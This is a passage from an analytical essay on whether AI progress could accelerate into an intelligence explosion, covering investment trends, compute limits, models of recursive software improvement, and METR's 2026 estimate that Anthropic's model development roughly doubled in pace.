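If spending kept growing at 70 percent a year, it would pass 5 percent of world output in 2031. By 2034 it would exceed everything the world now invests, about a quarter of output. The growth rate has to fall within about eight years, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Some of the $777 billion pays for things other than AI, and other companies also invest in AI, but even a twofold error in that figure would move the dates by only 16 months.

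Financial analysts expect the slowdown almost immediately. In the forecasts Vanguard collected, spending rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. The curve has the same shape as the IEA's solar projections, and analysts have been revising it upwards in the same way. The Next Web reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. FactSet (2026) notes that the expected peak in growth keeps moving later.

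Unlike the IEA in its early projections, the analysts have a concrete reason to expect a plateau, since the companies' own cash no longer covers their spending. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) argues from the case of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. Investors will presumably keep funding this as long as revenue keeps coming in. Epoch AI points out that the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year. If AI could do a tenth of that work, the $6.5 trillion in the table for 2030 might be a reasonable investment. Otherwise, spending will probably stop well short of that.

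Aircraft speeds and iPod storage stopped growing for lack of customers, but for now AI companies face too much demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts that demand for agents will soon exceed the supply of compute, which would raise the price of the most capable models.

### How much progress depends on compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better software halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That adds 1.5 doublings of effective compute a year, and fivefold annual growth in training compute adds another 2.3. Compute would then account for about 60 percent of progress, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate at the time of 60 to 95 percent. If each doubling of effective compute raises capability by the same amount, slower growth in compute would have these effects.

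| Growth in training compute | Doublings of effective compute a year | Pace of progress compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3.8 | 100% |
| 2.5-fold | 2.8 | 74% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.1 | 55% |
| None | 1.5 | 39% |

Even if training compute stopped growing, AI would still make some progress as long as software kept improving at the same rate. Software progress might slow, though, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments and discarded models as on final training runs.

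The 60 percent estimate also predates reasoning models, which changed the relationship between compute and capability. Since the first of them appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Reasoning, a new method, more than doubled the pace of progress while training compute kept growing at about the same rate, so a slowdown in compute growth doesn't have to slow progress by the same amount.

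### AI that builds its own hardware

All these limits assume that people design the chips and build the factories. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes what might happen if AI took over that work. Better AI would design better chips, which would run more and better AI. AI could also direct the building of chip factories and power stations, and eventually robots could do the physical work. Forethought estimates that, together with better software, these feedback loops could increase effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

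AI has begun, on a small scale, to help design the chips it runs on. In 2025 Google adopted a simpler arithmetic circuit, proposed by its AI system AlphaEvolve, for an upcoming chip. The high returns to research behind Moore's law suggest that this feedback loop could be powerful if better chips made it possible to run more AI researchers.

But a chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips. Even with existing equipment, a wafer spends about three months in production, and a new generation takes a year or more to go from a finished design to large numbers of working machines. This delay rules out strictly hyperbolic growth, because infinitely many generations of at least a year each would take infinitely long, however good the designers are. Growth might still accelerate for some time, since each generation could improve on the last by more than the one before did.

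The physics of today's chips also limits the growth of computing power. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated that chips of the present type could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40 percent a year, and at that rate they would reach the limit in 16 years. AI designers working twice as fast would reach it in eight, and further gains in efficiency would then require a different kind of computer.

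The loop through construction is even slower. The delays in this table are for projects run by people. Most come from the 2024 study, and the data centre figure comes from Epoch AI's current data.

| Step | Usual delay |
|---|---|
| Gas or solar power station | Under 2 years |
| Electrical transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Gigawatt data centre | About 2 years |
| Connecting a new power station to the grid | About 5 years |
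| Long-distance transmission line | About 10 years |

A new chip factory typically takes two to four years to build, and its most complex machines come from a single company, ASML in the Netherlands. AI could shorten some of these delays by planning better and keeping construction going day and night. It could do less to shorten the years of waiting for permits and grid connections, which depend on governments and utilities.

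Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how fast such an economy could grow. At first, AI would direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that build more robot factories could then double in number about once a year using present technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves within days or weeks. The estimate for that last stage relies on comparisons with living cells and on long extrapolations of falling costs, the kind of reasoning that critics call exponentialism.

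If the number of chip factories doubled every year and chip performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, computing power would grow about threefold a year, only slightly faster than it does now. But that growth could last longer. AI companies now get their money, electricity and wafers partly by taking them from the rest of the economy, and they can't keep doing that once they have most of the supply. Robot factories would expand the supply of all three.

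Growth in computing power for AI would eventually run into energy limits. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. An AI industry that used 100 gigawatts in 2030 and doubled every year would need 1 percent of that by 2044. If the power came from nuclear reactors, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Moving the machines into space would avoid this, but would require another industry to grow at the same pace.

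## The model of AI improving its own software

New chips take months to make and new factories take years, but a company can install better software on the chips it already has. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore base most of their case on software. Better training methods and more efficient programs let AI do more work with the same hardware, and some of that work can be research that improves the software further. On this view, progress could keep accelerating even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

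*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the argument in mathematical form. It starts from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which ideas get harder to find as technology improves. Jones used the model to explain why steady progress needs a growing number of researchers. The paper applies it to the case where the technology itself supplies the researchers.

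### How the model works

Let A be the level of software, such as the amount of useful work an AI does per unit of compute, and R the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is

(dA/dt) / A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures what extra researchers contribute. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A makes the next percentage gain twice as hard.

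With a fixed number of human researchers and a β of 1, software improves by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. Research effort has to grow to keep that percentage constant. If research effort R doubles n times a year and the software level A doubles g times, this requires λn = βg, so g/n = λ/β. This ratio is r, the returns to research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

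(dA/dt) / A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1. It stays exponential if the two are equal, and it slows if λ is smaller. The table shows all three cases with a β of 1 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 13% shorter | Same length | 23% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
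| Time to a thousandfold gain | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| Time to a millionfold gain | 3.6 years | 10 years | 136 years |
| Time to infinity | 3.9 years | Never | Never |

In the right-hand column, the growth rate falls, but software still improves by a larger amount each year than the year before. The curve has no inflection point and no ceiling, so it is not an S-curve. A critic who proves that r is below 1 has shown that the feedback would fade, but still needs a reason for a ceiling to show that AI would level off.

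An estimate of r doesn't give a date by itself, because how fast growth accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling is only 7 percent shorter than the last, and the curve reaches infinity in seven and a half years instead of just under four.

### Where the estimates of r come from

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. It was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and well above 1 in some other fields. In a March 2025 evidence review for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research. In their later paper, Davidson and Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale,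 the chance that r is above 1 is 58 percent.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives more recent estimates for three subfields of AI. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1.

Nobody has good records of research effort, so Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each subfield. This count leaves out engineers who never publish. If the number of authors doubled once a year while actual effort doubled 1.5 times a year, a measured r of 1.5 would really be 1. Author counts have become a poorer guide to effort because the large AI companies now keep much of their work secret.

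The very fast growth of compute over the same years creates a bias that is harder to remove, because some software improvements are worthwhile only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of compute in large training runs but rather little in small ones. The estimates may therefore attribute to researchers some gains that would not have appeared without more chips, in which case r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing. Most estimates also have a bias in the other direction, because they leave out improvements that developers make after a model's basic training, which have included the step to reasoning models.

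Ho and Whitfill themselves say that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments. An AI company could, for instance, halve the compute of some research teams and measure how much their progress slowed.

### From r to a tenfold speed-up

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, turned these estimates into a forecast. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, or an r of about 1.39. With these values, each doubling of software takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

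By then the formula is close to breaking down, since it reaches infinity at 19 months. Chan and colleagues say their result holds only if r stays at this level and no other bottleneck appears. The result also depends on two inputs that are open to doubt.

| Assumptions | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| As in Chan and colleagues | 17 months |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 34 months |
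| λ = 1, with the same r | 23 months |
| λ = 0.5, with the same r | 44 months |

The nine-month doubling is based on Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the compute needed to match GPT-2 on its basic training task fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is a halving about every nine months. The lower values of λ fit the economics of research better. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although some of them would probably duplicate each other's work. Such a high value may be a sign that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from growing compute.

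On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, and full automation would probably begin with a jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI working on a research task for up to eight hours produces about 500,000 tokens, so those chips could do the daily work of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands. Davidson and Houlden guess that such a jump would make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast at the start, with a middle value of eight. This initial speedup would not depend on the value of r.

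### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of additional researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. How much this matters depends on how easily more thought can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a company can replace one input with the other fairly easily, but when it is below 1, the two are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

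Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for runaway growth in each case. With σ above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the simple model. With σ below 1, the fixed stock of chips puts a cap on research effort, and growth can't run away unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has a share γ in research, the condition is

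(1 − γ) × r > 1

In this version of the model, γ equals compute's share of the research budget. An r of 1.39 meets the condition only if that share is below 28 percent, and an r of 1.2 only if it is below 17 percent. Leading AI companies almost certainly spend a larger share than that on chips, so the loop would fade if the historical estimates of r describe what happened when researchers and compute grew together.

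To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, they were presumably substituting one for the other. Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, far above the threshold. But an experiment may have to be nearly as large as the best models to be informative about them, and those models kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments of that size companies could run, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

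The data do not show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in their data, although the second estimate is supposed to measure how companies respond to that number. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate has better data, but if its version of the model were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

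Even when compute caps research effort, the cap may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson found that, under a standard formula with a σ of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If researchers and compute have equal weight in the formula and λ is 1, the largest possible speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

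| σ | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,000-fold |

Small differences in σ change the cap enormously, and the available data are consistent with both 0.5 and 0.91. The speed-up would also be temporary. With a β of 1, once software is 32 times better, further percentage gains are 32 times as hard, so a 32-fold research effort would only maintain today's pace. A 32-fold improvement is five doublings, or a little over three years of progress at one doubling every eight months. A company might make those gains very quickly, but progress would then become slower than it is now.

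A possible reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given quality takes half the compute, a company can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. Both inputs then rise with A, and the condition for runaway growth goes back to r > 1, even if neither input can replace the other. The reply holds only if experiments on models of a fixed quality remain informative. If researchers must always test their ideas on a model as large as the current best, each experiment takes the same share of the company's chips however efficient the software becomes.

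The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve these methods. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't help in the long run. A company that runs experiments at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many, but the number then stays constant. For it to keep growing, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

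### Training time

The model also assumes that the AI systems doing research improve continuously, but a company has to train each new system before using it, which can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) proves that this delay, like the delay between generations of chips, rules out infinite capability at a finite date unless the time between generations shrinks towards zero.

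The delay matters less for more modest forecasts. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software improves about 360-fold in the 17 months before progress becomes ten times as fast, and each doubling from the third on takes less than three months. If the company can upgrade its AI researchers only once every three months and everything else is unchanged, the 360-fold improvement takes about 27 months instead of 17, and software improves another fivefold in the next three months. The delay keeps the curve from ever becoming vertical, but progress is still so fast that few institutions would notice the difference.

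Companies could also shorten the wait by improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or by using more efficient methods to train an equally good model in less time. Efficiency gains used to shorten training cannot also be used to make the new model better. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the acceleration take only about 20 percent longer, although the delay would be greater if progress were otherwise extremely fast.

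Ord also describes a kind of growth that lies between the exponential and the hyperbolic. If

dA/dt = A × log(A)

the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time keeps shrinking, but A stays finite at every date. Such growth could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number increased. Ord considers this a narrow possibility in the continuous model, but the time needed for each generation makes it much broader. Measurements that show AI progress speeding up are therefore compatible with a curve that has no vertical end.

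### Diminishing returns and the meaning of better software

The model already includes Thorstad's main argument against an intelligence explosion, that good ideas become harder to find. Diminishing returns stop the loop only if β is larger than λ, and in the chip industry they were not that strong. Princeton CITP puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. The estimates of r are an attempt to meet that burden, but with ranges as wide as Ho and Whitfill's, they meet it only in part.

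The sceptics have a better argument against the assumption that doubling A doubles research effort. The assumption is close to true by definition if A is the efficiency with which a company runs its models, because doubling that efficiency lets it run twice as many copies. But the published estimates of r are based on training efficiency. More efficient training produces more capable models instead of more copies, and nobody knows how to convert capability into an equivalent number of researchers. If research effort rises only as A^s, runaway growth requires s × r to be above 1. With an r of 1.39, s must be above about 0.72. If designing machines is like chess, as the Princeton post suggests, s could be well below that.

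Ord notes that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He regards them as a rough lower bound, because developers can always make AI cleverer when that works better than making it cheaper. This reassures proponents only if additional copies can do all the work, and Chan and colleagues doubt that any number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius.

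*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this distinction by treating research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Greater efficiency lets AI do more work on its own tasks, while greater capability shrinks the share left to people. In the strictest case, where no task can make up for another, research can speed up at most tenfold while people still have to do a tenth of the work. The limit disappears only as AI takes over the remaining tasks. A forecast based on efficiency alone has to assume that AI has already taken them over.

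In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects several kinds of friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He argues that the more agents and compute a company applies to a problem, the more repetition and waste it gets. In the model, this means a low λ. The worry is reasonable because copies of one AI may all have the same idea, while a thousand people would have different ones. But with a β of 1, any positive λ makes software progress curve upwards, though perhaps only slightly. Progress would be linear only if λ were zero, meaning that extra AI researchers contributed nothing.

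### Naam's estimate of the missing strength

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But he concludes from current data that this feedback loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". He still expects progress to remain very fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

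Naam's chart of the loop links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own rough calculation puts the loop much closer to sustaining acceleration than Naam does. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For acceleration to sustain itself without more people or chips, each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so the loop would need to be 1.7 times as strong. With the same threshold, Naam's range implies an actual effect of between 1.5 and 3 percent per point.

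Such a low figure is possible. The ECI record has been rising by about 14 points a year, so it has gained roughly 23 points since the first widely used coding agents came out in early 2025. At 9 percent per point, AI research would have become seven times as productive. The AI Futures Project's later estimate is that AI made progress at Anthropic only 1.7 times as fast, which works out to 2.3 percent per point. At that rate, the loop would be about six and a half times too weak, in the middle of Naam's range. The comparison is rough, because the pace of progress also depends on compute and can lag behind researchers' productivity. Still, it suggests that much of Cunningham and colleagues' 9 percent may come from engineers overestimating how much AI helps them.

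Naam's estimate is more doubtful as a guide to the future. He asks whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, while current data describe companies in which people still do much of the research. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software raises total research effort by a percent. The condition for self-sustaining growth is then

a × r > 1

With an r of 1.39, a has to reach 0.72. A loop that is five to ten times too weak has an a between 0.07 and 0.14, as one would expect while people remain the bottleneck. Full automation raises a to 1, which makes the loop strong enough even if r stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues find that the effect per point has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Assuming that the loop will stay as weak as it is now would also be an extrapolation.

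Naam also argues, more convincingly, that developers may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. In the model with a β near 1 and a λ of 1, research effort has to grow about as fast as software to keep growth exponential. Companies have so far achieved this by hiring people and buying chips. If spending on chips slows, AI has to make up for the lost growth in research effort before it can speed up progress.

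Cunningham and colleagues add that the acceleration might be confined to narrow abilities. AI could keep getting better at finding more efficient algorithms, a task with clear scores, without improving as much at the broader work that most of the economy needs.

### How far software could go

Software cannot improve forever on a fixed number of chips, so r must eventually fall below 1. Ord expects runaway growth to look hyperbolic for a time and then flatten, like an S-curve with a steeper middle. Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much progress would happen before growth flattens. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. They define a year of progress as a year at the recent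 pace, including the contribution from compute.

Davidson and Houlden's guesses about the ceiling explain much of the difference between those two figures. Effective compute has been doubling about 3.8 times a year, so ten years of progress is 38 doublings, or an almost 300-billion-fold improvement. Their lowest ceiling is a millionfold improvement, or about five years of progress, and their highest allows about 14 years. If the ceiling is in the lower half of that range, no value of r can produce ten years of progress from software alone.

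Three years of progress is about 11 doublings, and the initial jump in research effort could provide most of them. The table assumes that β is 1 and that automation initially makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes one month instead of eight.

| r | Result of the first year |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | Reaches the ceiling within 8 months |
| 1 | 3.2 years of progress |
| 0.7 | 1.7 years of progress |

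The debate centers on the threshold at r = 1, which separates growth that reaches the ceiling from growth that fades first. But even a loop that fades could make the first year unusually fast. When r is above 1, the height of the ceiling barely affects when growth reaches it. In this section's first table, with its six-month doubling, raising the ceiling from a millionfold to ten million billion times delays the end of the explosion by less than three months.

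Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and doubts that it matters much in practice whether one happens. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he argues that AI already exceeds people in many respects and that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not an explosion takes place in 2027. Arithmetic gives this view some support. If software efficiency keeps doubling every eight months, it will have improved almost a millionfold by 2040, and a millionfold is the lowest of Davidson and Houlden's ceilings. An explosion that stopped there would produce about the same improvement some years earlier.

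But Smith's date assumes another 13 years of ordinary progress, which would require research effort to keep growing throughout. With an r below 1 and no further growth in people or chips, progress would fall well short of that. The timing also matters to anyone who has to prepare. Chan and colleagues give the example of biological weapons. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine.

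## Anthropic's measured speed-up in 2026

Estimates of the returns to research come from years when people did nearly all the research, so they are only weak evidence of what happens once AI does much of it. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic, where that change was under way. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

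### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

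Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and the result depends on the method.

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
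| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

If 1.9 is right, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case adding the competitors distorts the comparison. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up, which would be real progress for the company but would not mean that the best AI in the world was improving twice as fast.

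All these figures are for well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and usually an answer that a program can check. They are weak evidence about work that requires judgement.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors contributed in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Progress can speed up this much without help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after about April 2024, when AI was doing little research, and credited reasoning models. Outsiders can't judge whether something similar happened in 2026, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80 percent figure.

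METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is better evidence than a curve that shows no bend, because METR looked at the inputs to research and not only at the results. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks too. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop in which AI improves AI.)

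### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. Automation of research, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had given its research a large speed-up, but by a factor of less than 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

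The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter, and "about 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

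In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### From a doubled pace to researchers ten times as fast

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concludes from the public version that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She also argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her calculation has four steps.

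| Quantity | Speed-up | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 times | METR's estimate is right |
| Software progress | 2 to 3 times | Training compute grows no faster than before |
| Researchers' labour, at first | 4 to 9 times | Labour and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before |
| Researchers' labour, now | About 10 times | Ideas have become harder to find |

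Progress in effective compute comes partly from software and partly from training compute. If software provides a share s of normal progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, a total pace of m times normal requires software to improve

k = 1 + (m − 1)/s

times as fast. With m at 2, k is 3 if software's share is a half and 2.5 if it is two thirds. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain. The formula also assumes that every extra point on the index takes the same multiple of effective compute.

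Cotra uses a simple formula in which software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute for experiments. If that compute follows its previous trend, making software improve k times as fast takes k² times as much labour. Doubling the speed therefore takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times.

This is the weakest step, because it assumes that Anthropic did not give its much faster researchers more chips than planned. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. He uses a similar formula, with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If both inputs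 rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain. AI then accounts for 44 of METR's 80 percentage points.

Tadepalli's assumption would also remove the squaring from Cotra's calculation. If doubling both labour and compute doubles software progress, a two- to threefold speed-up in software requires researchers to be only two to three times as fast. The truth probably lies between the two assumptions. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic can't use the same chip for an experiment and a paying customer at once, so it may not have been able to expand its experiments in proportion to its labour. Knowing how much it did expand them would settle a large part of the disagreement.

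Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growing staff and compute made up for this. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI's help has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. She puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps 10 times today, and stresses that it could be much more or less.

In the model of AI improving its own software, this depends heavily on β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose software normally doubles 1.5 times a year and has been improving 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is then about 1.1 doublings ahead of its old trend. With a β of 1, further progress takes 2.2 times the research effort, which means almost 5 times the labour if experiments can't expand. The required speed-up then rises from about 6 to 30. A β of about a third would give Cotra's figure of 10.

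### How fast are the researchers really?

Cotra's figure agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models speed them up about 12 times. This agreement is weak support, because the calculation can give anything from 2 to 30 and people judge their own productivity badly. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also cited earlier research in which respondents to similar surveys were poorly calibrated.

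A tenfold speed-up is also a very strong claim. Cotra compares it to living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, so that researchers think, read, talk and write code ten times faster, rather than to each researcher having ten helpers. If people still had to do a fifth of the old work at the old speed, and nothing could make up for it, they could be at most five times as fast. For a speed-up of 12, they could do less than a twelfth of the old work at the old speed. But Anthropic writes, in an essay on AI that builds AI, that Claude matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment while large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

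Other evidence suggests smaller numbers, though it measures different things. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies a more than twofold speed-up from coding agents alone, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

Only one of these studies used random assignment. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot on one task with a clear score. Nobody worked without AI, so the study doesn't measure the total speed-up from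 AI. It does show that the help people get from AI can grow considerably from one model to another.

### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra goes further in the subtitle, writing that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Critics call this kind of step exponentialism, although an exponential trend has a constant growth rate, and this extrapolation assumes that the rate, having risen once, will keep rising.

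A simple calculation shows what such an extrapolation involves. Measure progress in years' worth at the old pace. Suppose that m years' worth of progress raised the pace from 1 to m, and that every further m years' worth multiplies it by m again. For m = 2, the next two years' worth takes 8.7 months, the two after that 4.3 months, and so on. The curve becomes vertical after

1 / ln(m) years

where ln is the natural logarithm.

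| Pace now, compared with the old pace | Time until the curve becomes vertical |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 10.5 years |
| 1.4 times | 3 years |
| 1.9 times | 19 months |
| 2 times | 17 months |
| 3 times | 11 months |

These figures all come from METR's own ranges, and they spread the date over almost ten years. The assumption about timing matters just as much. If the doubled pace is an average over a year in which the pace rose continuously from its old level, the same kind of curve becomes vertical in January 2027. That curve would also require Anthropic to be progressing already at nearly five times the old pace, far above the three times that METR would find unsurprising.

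Enough progress could produce superintelligence without the curve going vertical. With a pace of 2, the calculation gives about three and a half years' worth of progress in the next twelve months. So the claim holds if that much progress is enough to reach superintelligence, or if the current pace is near the top of METR's range. Either is possible, but METR's data don't show that either is true.

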